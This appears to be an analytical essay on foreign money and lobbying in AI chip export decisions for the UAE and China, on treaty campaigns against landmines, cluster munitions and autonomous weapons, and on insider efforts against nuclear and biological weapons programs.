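The United Arab Emirates wants to become a world center of AI and needs American chips to do it. (Chips are easier to control than published AI models, which anyone can copy.) In earlier years Washington refused to let the country's main AI company, G42, have the most advanced ones, because it had close ties to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42. He is also the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. According to the Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a reprint from the *Wall Street Journal*, he began pressing for chips in the last two years of the Biden administration. The main events since then are these:

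- January 13, 2025: the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule that capped the AI computing power available to dozens of countries. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists the UAE among them, along with India, Israel and Poland.
- January 16, 2025: four days before President Trump's second inauguration, a company owned by Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business that the Trump family had recently started.
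- March 2025: Trump received Tahnoon at the White House.
- May 2025: the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the Biden rule, although exporters still needed licenses for most of the Middle East, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains. Trump visited Abu Dhabi, and the two governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation that included chips.
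- Later in 2025: Washington authorized the UAE and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 advanced chips each, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026).
- July 10, 2026: the Commerce Department moved the UAE to a list of close export-control partners and approved G42 and its cloud division, Core42, to receive advanced chips without a license.

Some press accounts exaggerated the effect of the July rule. The rule widened the exceptions to licensing but did not abolish licensing, according to Squire Patton Boggs's *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026). A company in the UAE can use the exceptions only if the department has approved it by name.

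The official reasons were mainly military. The Federal Register notice, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), cites Emirati help in the war with Iran, along with the country's export controls and its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE had reaffirmed a commitment to match its own data centers with investment in American ones. During the war, the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz.

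The payments to the Trump family are also well documented. Meduza's *Шейх из Абу-Даби стремится создать мировую столицу ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that the buyer paid half of the $500 million at once. Of that half, $187 million went to entities linked to the Trump family and at least $31 million to entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy. Trump later disclosed receiving $263 million from the sale. In a separate deal, MGX, an investment fund that Tahnoon also controls, used World Liberty's dollar-linked cryptocurrency to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance.

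The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's family or with World Liberty's executives. His denial leaves open the possibility that officials knew what the president wanted without having such a conversation.

### What the Emirati money bought

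The UAE made two kinds of payment. It publicly announced its investment pledges, which eventually reached $1.4 trillion, and the American government could defend them at home as a gain for the country. The money for the World Liberty stake went to the president's family and associates, and journalists revealed the buyer about a year later. In the auction model, the pledges and the military help count toward national welfare, while the payment for the stake is closer to a contribution. Both pushed the decision the same way, so it is impossible to tell from the outcome which of them mattered.

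The *Journal* found that Tahnoon gained unprecedented access to Trump and senior members of his cabinet after the investment, and inferred that this access probably led to the chip agreement. Commerce staff had recommended against loosening controls on the UAE, partly because outsiders might get into G42's poorly protected systems. Senior officials, including Kessler, disregarded them, according to a Russian-language Mail.ru account of *Politico*'s reporting. One former employee said the result had felt settled in advance. The decision to overrule staff shows that someone senior wanted the deal, but it doesn't show why they wanted it.

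In the July rule, the department says it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX. That sentence deserves particular suspicion because it gives no reason, and Emirati help against Iran doesn't obviously explain a promise to a single investment fund. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify about the rule.

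Other evidence suggests that Washington would have sold the chips anyway. Saudi Arabia got the same allowance in 2025, and in November 2026 the United States approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, up to 200,000 of them for data centers owned by American companies. Neither country is known to have bought a stake in World Liberty. The comparison is imperfect because both countries' sovereign wealth funds had invested in the private equity firm of Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. The July 2026 upgrade also came 18 months after the World Liberty deal but only months after the UAE joined the war. Emirati officials renewed their request once the fighting began, and people familiar with the talks said the officials got a better reception than before.

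The war best explains the timing of the July upgrade. The case that private money influenced the 2025 agreement is stronger but still circumstantial. No published record shows that an official traded chips for the investment, and the administration had already decided to drop the Biden limits for many countries at once.

G42's approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless G42 becomes a "U.S. company" or the Commerce Department renews the approval. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found that export-control specialists had never seen such a condition and did not know whether incorporating in an American state would satisfy it. G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American company. Such a sale would be easy to verify, but Emirati leaders might find it hard to defend at home because they would be giving up control of their national champion.

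In November 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted remote access to chips. Under the new rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will give companies based in China more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips provide. Under the July rule, G42's approval did not override controls of this type, so G42 would need permission to serve Chinese customers on that scale.

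### Nvidia's lobbying over China

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is an American company lobbying its own government, so the foreign money at stake is its revenue from Chinese customers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the Chinese market for AI chips could reach about $50 billion in the coming years.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, but from April 2025 it needed a license to sell that chip there too. RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reports that Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result. Officials cleared the H20 later that year. In December 2025, after meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

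Under the formal rule, which appeared on January 15, 2026, the government reviews each license application instead of presuming it will refuse. The Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. The chips must also pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff.

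That tariff is an open payment for permission, but it is too small to explain the policy. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200-generation chips in the quarter ending October 25, 2026. If the tariff applied to all of those sales, it would have raised $600 million.

Huang had lobbied for months before the decision, arguing that shutting American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Kessler defended the rule on similar grounds, saying controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had come to worry that the bans were speeding up China's development of its own chips. Huang may have persuaded them, but they could also see Huawei's progress for themselves, and Trump wanted an agreement with Xi.

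Nvidia also asked to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The lobbying probably did make the H200 decision more likely, since Huang had direct access to Trump, a specific request and an argument that officials later used in public. Any estimate of how much more likely would be guesswork without internal records.

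Nvidia's Jensen Huang told House investigators that the administration had asked for the company's $25 million donation to Trump's new White House ballroom, according to the Hindustan Times' *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Marathon Interview With Lawmakers*. A company that depends on licenses may find such a request hard to refuse, even if nobody mentions chips. The donation is on record, but any link to the H200 decision is only an inference.

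Nvidia also needed permission from Beijing. By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that none had received any, because the buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. The government wanted them to use domestic chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in American ones. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. The Chinese government is unlikely to have paid for the change in American policy, since it then blocked most of the imports.

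### Exposure and its aftermath

The politics changed in November 2026, when Huang resigned after acknowledging a relationship with a Chinese businesswoman. US officials believe she was a spy, and her former company is under investigation for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang told lawmakers he did not believe she was a spy and that, as far as he knew, her company had not diverted any chips. Beijing denied trying to spy on him. The suspicion does little to explain his lobbying, because Nvidia already had a strong commercial reason to want Chinese sales.

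On November 17, 2026, Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping H200 chips to China, without explaining why. Two days later Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a rarely exercised power to publish data on export licenses for AI chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that companies had asked to send China 3.4 million AI chips and that the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered chips from both Nvidia and its competitor AMD. The approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The Pentagon lists both companies as linked to the Chinese military.

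AI chip export approvals are a poor measure of how many chips reached China. Mathur (2026) found in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the documents marked several of the largest orders as "not shipped." According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), Kessler had told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few.

Trump then intervened on Huang's behalf, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23. *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) reports that the board said senior government officials had assured it that his return posed no security risk. The president was now lobbying the company, which makes it even harder to tell which side was influencing the other.

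In early December 2026 the January rule still allowed H200 sales, though Nvidia was making none. In an interview with House investigators on December 1, Huang again argued against strict controls. The interview record contains 138 answers of "I do not recall," according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). The two committees that released the record want Congress to pass tighter controls before the end of the year. The Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee has announced a subpoena for Lutnick. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have promised further investigations.

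## Treaty campaigns from landmines to autonomous weapons

Governments also spend openly on advocacy abroad. Canada, Norway and others that wanted to ban particular weapons have funded groups campaigning for other governments to agree. The best-known result is the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. Campaigners used much the same method against cluster munitions, and since 2012 have used it against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without anyone approving each strike.

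### How campaigners got landmines banned

Aid workers and veterans started the campaign for the landmine treaty, whereas great powers start most arms treaties. *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford 2000) traces how they did it. Rutherford was not a neutral observer, since he had lost his legs to a mine in Somalia and co-founded the Landmine Survivors Network, one of the groups whose work he describes.

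The campaigners began by documenting harm. A 1991 study found more than 30,000 amputees among Cambodia's 8.5 million people. Red Cross hospitals reported that 100 mine injuries required about 103 units of blood, compared with about 45 for 100 war wounds of all kinds. Many of the other figures were badly inflated. To reach one estimate of 10 million mines in Afghanistan, already reduced from 35 million, Soviet forces would have had to lay 3,000 a day for nine years. Estimates for the Gulf War fell from 9 million mines to about 1.7 million after a survey. Few people questioned these numbers until late 1997, when the treaty was nearly ready to sign.

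Campaigners next turned to the law of war, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. They argued that a mine can't make that distinction and that the officer who lays it can't weigh the harm it will do years later. Robert Sherman, an American arms control official, replied that shells and bombs can't tell a child from a soldier either, though he conceded that mines are unusual in staying dangerous long after a war. The international campaign argued that the limited military usefulness of mines didn't justify the suffering they caused. In April 1996 the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation paid for a full-page letter in the *New York Times* in which fifteen retired commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, backed a ban. South Africa's defense minister later told Rutherford that Schwarzkopf's support had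 greatly influenced the South African government.

The campaigners also needed governments to sponsor a treaty. Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995. Canada put campaigners on its delegations to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 UN agreement under which states negotiate limits on weapons by consensus. In May 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them, because Russia, China, India and the United States wanted to keep using them.

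Canada then took the issue out of the CCW. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. The United States joined only for the final drafting, in Oslo in September 1997, and made five demands, including exceptions for Korea and for antipersonnel mines packaged with antitank mines. The other delegations rejected them. Had the talks required consensus, Washington could have blocked the text. More than 120 states signed that December.

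Finally, campaigners set out to make the weapon disreputable even for countries that refused to sign. They gave reporters lists of "good guys" and put survivors on stage at conferences. They also agreed to leave strict inspections out of the treaty so that more states would join, although this made cheating easier.

### How much of this was the campaign's doing?

By 1999 the number of countries producing antipersonnel mines had fallen from 54 to 16, according to the campaign's own monitoring report. Russia, China and the United States stayed outside the treaty but stopped exporting mines. Rutherford treats such changes as evidence that pressure worked on non-signers too. But the American export ban dates from 1992, five years before the treaty. The veterans' foundation had urged the Senate to pass the ban, so it is good evidence that the campaigners had influence, but not that the treaty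 did. Russia, meanwhile, kept laying mines in Chechnya.

Britain changed its position within months. Princess Diana called for a ban on landmines while visiting Angola with the Red Cross in January 1997, and government politicians criticized her. Tony Blair's Labour Party won power in May and announced a ban, initially reserving the right to use mines in exceptional circumstances but soon dropping that exception. Rutherford gives Diana and the British groups much of the credit. But Labour had made the ban an election promise, so the change of government explains more of the reversal than her trip does. Campaigners deserve more credit for the removal of the exception, since the government had already met most of its promise and came under pressure to go further.

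A rival explanation is that states gave up mines because they didn't need them. As of March 1999, 71 percent of states in the Middle East and North Africa and 60 percent in the Asia-Pacific region had not signed the treaty, compared with 6 percent in the Americas. That pattern suggests that a country's security largely determined whether it joined, but it doesn't explain why there was a treaty to join. No government proposed a ban when Soviet forces mined Afghanistan heavily in the 1980s, and Rutherford presents strong evidence that campaigners put the idea before governments. He is more careful about whether the groups' work led states to sign, and calls any argument that it did "hypothetical."

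### Blinding lasers and cluster munitions

In October 1995, while the mine talks were stalling, states agreed under the same convention to ban blinding lasers, and nobody had to leave the consensus forum to do it. Several countries were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The Red Cross had asked eye specialists and psychiatrists to describe what mass blinding would do to an army's veterans, and Human Rights Watch publicized American laser programs. The Pentagon had resisted a ban, but in September 1995, a few weeks before the vote, it renounced lasers designed to blind permanently.

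The protocol on blinding lasers forbids only weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It does not forbid lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or temporarily dazzle. Armies could therefore give up blinding lasers, which few had in service, and keep every laser they already depended on. All of them could also imagine their own troops being blinded. This case shows that campaigners can win a ban before a weapon has caused many casualties, at least when the weapon is easy to define and has little military value.

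Governments found cluster munitions harder to give up. These bombs and shells scatter smaller explosives over a wide area, and many of the explosives fail to go off on impact but can explode later if a civilian picks them up. Israel's heavy use of cluster munitions in southern Lebanon in 2006 left hundreds of thousands of these smaller explosives unexploded. When CCW members refused to negotiate a ban that November, Norway started talks outside the convention, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not join.

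The negotiators exempted some newer weapons from the treaty. A munition is exempt if it has fewer than ten submunitions and each one meets requirements that include being able to detect and attack a single target and to destroy itself if it fails. Several European armies owned weapons like this, so the exemption made it easier for their governments to sign. As a result, a treaty that humanitarian groups fought for accepts some automatic targeting as a safety feature.

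The stigma had some effect in countries that had not signed the treaty. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and political difficulty getting export sales approved. But the United States kept its stockpile, and in July 2023 it began sending cluster shells to Ukraine, which was short of ordinary shells. The CCW's consensus rule has also helped the campaigners. In 2011 the United States backed a weaker CCW agreement on cluster munitions, and supporters of the 2008 treaty blocked it because it would have made the weapons acceptable again.

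### Who paid the campaigners

The landmine campaign first received private American money, then government grants. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation employed Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign from its early days and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with it. Canada helped fund Mines Action Canada, the coalition that was lobbying Canada's own ministers. Norway supported Norwegian People's Aid, which both cleared mines and campaigned against them. Both governments also helped fund the Landmine Monitor, the annual report in which campaigners check whether states are keeping their promises. The Cluster Munition Coalition received money from a Princess Diana memorial fund and from Norway, which was leading the treaty talks at the time.

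Six organizations from the United States, Britain, France and Germany launched the landmine campaign in October 1992, four years before Axworthy's invitation. Government money did not create the campaign or determine its aim, so in the earlier calculation, foreign funding added little to the chance that a campaign would exist. It probably added more to the campaign's reach, since it paid for research and conferences and brought people from mined countries to the negotiations. Rutherford does not examine funding, so it is unclear from his evidence how much the groups achieved by argument and how much with sympathetic governments' money.

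Canadian groups spent several years persuading their foreign ministry, which then helped them persuade other governments. This open campaign was quite different from a rival secretly paying for one-sided restraint, because other governments could see who was involved and Canada would also have to follow the rule it was asking them to accept.

### Leaving the landmine treaty

All five countries that have left the landmine treaty border Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania notified the UN that they were withdrawing on June 27, 2025, Finland on July 10 and Poland on August 20. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last in February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so.

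The defense ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that the military threat to NATO's eastern members had grown significantly and that their forces needed every option for defending their territory. Russia had never joined the treaty and had mined large parts of Ukraine. Mines are cheap and could slow an invading army while allies sent help. The decisions to withdraw were also popular. Finland's parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18.

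Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the treaty a withdrawal cannot take effect while the withdrawing country is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and several members objected.

These governments had come to believe that their security depended on landmines, contrary to Rutherford's claim in 2000 that "state security does not depend on landmines." The withdrawals support the rival explanation of the treaty's success, that states kept the ban as long as it required little sacrifice. Norway, which also borders Russia, is the important exception. It has stayed in the treaty, and its foreign minister warned that leaving would weaken the stigma for armies elsewhere. Norway had led the campaign for these treaties and had more of its reputation invested in them.

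The ban still affects the five countries that left. Finland had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015, so it has to make or buy new ones. About 160 states remain in the treaty, and no country outside Russia's neighborhood has left.

### Autonomous weapons reach the UN

Ten organizations, several of which had worked on the landmine campaign, formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012. Jody Williams was again among the leaders. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the coalition now wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. A person would still activate such a weapon but might not know exactly what, when or where it would strike.

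On November 19, 2012, Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Two days later, the Pentagon issued a directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Officials must have drafted the directive before they could read the report, so here too the order of events can mislead readers about the report's influence. The directive also sets up a review for autonomous weapons rather than prohibiting them.

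CCW members held their first meeting on the subject in 2014 and set up a group of government experts that began work in 2017. As progress slowed, supporters of a treaty also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. These are the votes in its First Committee, which handles disarmament:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
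| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The vote totals barely changed, but the resolutions became more demanding. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the secretary-general for a report. The October 29, 2026, resolution called on CCW members to "advance to negotiations," according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), published by the advocacy group Lex International. These resolutions aren't binding, so a government can vote for one and still resist a treaty.

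The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and switched under President Trump, though even the Biden administration had wanted voluntary standards instead of a treaty. Russia says existing law is enough and prefers open-ended discussion. India has called a binding treaty premature. It voted no in 2023 but was not among the five opponents in 2026. China was not among them either. It has said since 2018 that it could support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines these as only systems that nobody can stop once they are running and that change their own behavior in unexpected ways. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

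Supporters of binding rules include Austria, Brazil, Mexico, the Red Cross, the pope and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The public seems to agree. Løvold reports a survey by the polling company Dynata and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI, in which 94 percent of British respondents favored a treaty. Such polls are poor predictors of policy. In a 1996 Gallup survey, 83 percent of Russians and 82 percent of Indians wanted their country to sign a landmine ban, but neither country has signed one.

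### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's members meet every five years to review the convention, and the 2026 conference in Geneva was the campaign's best opportunity so far. The expert group had reached consensus on the elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it would be binding. Seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian diplomat who chaired the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

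The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday, November 21. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number at 98. Ukraine relies heavily on drones, but the Ukrainian news site LB.ua lists it among the countries that supported a protocol or would accept one. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and negotiators spent hours on a few words.

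Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate." The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said members had settled on "develop" instead. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, saying that a binding treaty is "still open; it's not closed." The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down."

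The 2026 mandate on autonomous weapons commits members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to produce a text, which earlier mandates did not. They probably would not have got that far without years of campaigning. But no government gave up a weapon in the Geneva talks or promised to, and every member can still veto the text and its legal status. The convention has not produced a new protocol since 2003.

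### Why landmines are a poor guide

In *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, Horowitz and Macdonald (2017) predicted much of this difficulty. They credited the campaign with copying the landmine groups' organization, publicity and legal arguments, but doubted these would be enough because autonomous weapons are so different from landmines.

The largest difference between landmines and autonomous weapons is military value. By the 1990s, newer technology could do most of what mines did. Autonomous systems might stop a swarm of missiles faster than people can react, or keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to a drone. A state that gave them up could be at a serious disadvantage against one that didn't. Campaigners answer that they don't want to ban all autonomy, and that their two-part proposal would allow defenses against incoming missiles. That helps, but states would still have to agree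 on which systems to ban. A drone that hunts tanks, for example, is hard to classify because it targets an object but also kills the crew.

Most of the harm from autonomous weapons also has yet to happen, whereas landmine campaigners could introduce ministers to people who had lost legs. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without contact with an operator, but it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone while operating that way. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* cites activists who say that armed forces have used such drones in a few conflicts, though not yet widely. Horowitz and Macdonald add that accurate machines, which don't get tired or seek revenge, might spare some civilians.

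Campaigners reply that governments banned blinding lasers without waiting for victims, and that delay will make autonomous weapons too common to control. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could also get autonomous weapons. The argument for acting early is sound, since a weapon is easier to give up before armies have trained with it and factories depend on making it. But the laser ban succeeded partly because few armies wanted the weapon, and many more want autonomous drones.

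Autonomous weapons are also hard to define. Horowitz and Macdonald note that some homing missiles arguably select their own targets after launch, while Britain at that time reserved the term for machines with advanced cognitive abilities. Demanding "meaningful human control" instead of defining the weapon shifts the dispute to what "meaningful" means. The experts' agreement on elements before the 2026 conference suggests that governments can narrow these disagreements, so definition is probably a smaller obstacle now than in 2017.

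Inspection may be the hardest problem. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse and watch soldiers destroy them. Autonomy is mostly software, so a drone that waits for an operator's approval one day could attack without it the next, after an update. The landmine treaty also had weak inspections, but a mine injury reveals that someone laid a mine. The wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person approved the strike. A treaty could require armies to keep records of who authorized each attack. Those records would be useful in a country that investigates its own soldiers, but an enemy would have little reason to believe them.

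Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to leave the CCW, as Canada and Norway did. Enough states support a treaty to write one in the General Assembly or at a separate conference. If the leading developers didn't join, the treaty would mainly bind countries that buy these weapons or rarely use them. It could still shrink the export market, as the cluster munitions treaty seems to have done, and give companies and engineers who refuse such work a rule to cite. But neither effect would prevent the American or Russian military from buying autonomous weapons made at home.

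## When the state controls the program

When a government owns a program, it can use secrecy laws to hide it from the public. Then only the scientists, officers, advisers and perhaps a few legislators cleared to know about it can object. They can't rally the public, and their superiors control what reaches the top. But an insider who persuades the right official can end the program without having to win over companies, shareholders or a parliament.

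### The Chicago scientists in 1945

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the secret American program to build the atomic bomb, sent the War Department a report on how to use it. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The scientists argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement against a nuclear arms race. For readers who thought such an agreement was hopeless, they argued that revealing the bomb would start the race, so the United States should delay doing so while it built up a large stock, which they thought would take five or six years.

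Secrecy weakened the scientists' case, and they recognized this. The Franck Report described a danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware," and it had to cite polls about poison gas to suggest that Americans might oppose the attack. A military censor later inked out one of the report's sentences and changed others. One change reduced the bomb's destructive power from a million times that of a rocket to a thousand times.

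Their proposal did get a hearing. Four leading physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised the Interim Committee, the senior officials considering how to use the bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they concluded that no technical demonstration would convince Japan to surrender. In their letter of June 16, which appears in Famous Trials' *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons* (1945), they did recommend telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. On June 21 the committee decided that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. Secrecy left Franck's group with nobody else to appeal to, but it doesn't fully explain the failure, since scientists with better access had advised against the proposal.

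Leo Szilard, a member of the group, tried to reach President Truman directly. On July 17, he and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed, public surrender terms (Szilard, 1945, *A Petition to the President of the United States*). The petition went up the chain of command to General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves held it until August, an assistant to Secretary of War Henry Stimson filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it. Groves was also looking for ways to act against Szilard, as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* recounts. Officials later made lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the lists were for retaliation, which is plausible but unproven.

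The petition might have changed little even if Truman had read it. On July 26 the Allies published surrender terms that did not mention the atomic bomb, and Japan's government dismissed them. Truman could have decided that this largely met the petitioners' condition.

Szilard had himself campaigned for secrecy before the United States entered the war, urging physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission so that Germany would not learn from them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes a study by Katja Grace, which found that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best and probably contributed to later censorship.

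### Civilian control in 1946

After Hiroshima the bomb was public knowledge, so the scientists could take their case to voters. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have allowed serving military officers to hold the top posts in atomic energy and set heavy penalties for breaking secrecy. Its sponsors wanted to pass it quickly, and the House committee at first held only one day of hearings. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos organized a federation, lobbied Congress, briefed reporters and spoke to civic groups. Szilard testified against the bill. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative that gave control to a civilian commission.

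The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine the Chicago scientists had started, published a declassified version of the Franck Report on May 1, 1946 (*Bulletin*, *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, 2020). Truman signed McMahon's bill on August 1.

The scientists probably deserve much of the credit for stopping the first bill, which had been moving fast until they objected. Truman's budget officials also helped, because they disliked an agency that the president could barely control. The scientists were also asking for less than in 1945, since Congress had to decide only who would manage the program. The new commission kept strict secrecy and went on making bombs.

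The scientists did not get international control of atomic energy, which had been Franck's main goal. Hatz cites research by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who describe the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when officials seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive. The American plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to another study Hatz reviews. Campaigning in the United States could win votes in Congress but did not influence Stalin.

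### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon ended the American program to make biological weapons, which had begun during the Second World War, and limited further research to defense. Neither decision required a vote in Congress. He promised only not to use chemical weapons first, and kept the stockpile.

Since 1963, when he spent a summer working for the government's arms control agency, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had wanted the United States to end its biological weapons program. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he remembers a colonel at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick telling him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best reason to stop, because the United States could afford nuclear weapons and had no interest in showing poorer countries a cheap substitute.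 He decided that only the president could end the program.

President Johnson did not end it. According to Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018), Meselson co-wrote a 1967 letter, signed by 5,000 other scientists, that urged Johnson to review the policy and not to use such weapons in Vietnam. Meselson's access improved after Nixon's election, when Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard, became national security adviser. Meselson recalls that when they ran into each other at Boston's airport, Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing," and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

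Meselson now says he and Kissinger were already good friends by then. But in a November 1969 letter, apparently to Kissinger, Meselson (1969) regretted that the *New York Times* had called them close friends and neighbors, and said he didn't even know where Kissinger had lived in Cambridge. He may have been trying to spare Kissinger embarrassment. Still, the letter is a reason not to base the whole explanation on their friendship.

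Meselson's papers also arrived during a formal review. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for one in the spring of 1969, and Nixon ordered it in May. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep biological weapons, but civilian officials, including Laird, saw little military use for them. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and a change in the weather can ruin an attack. The United States could also deter a biological attack with its nuclear weapons.

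Public anger was mostly about chemicals. In March 1968, thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve gas test. The next year, members of Congress attacked a plan to carry old gas munitions across the country by rail and sink them at sea, and critics at home and abroad objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The reviewer in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology) doubts that the sheep deaths influenced Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons, since a chemical had killed them. The reviewer considers a more plausible influence to be defense planners' fear that hostile countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb."

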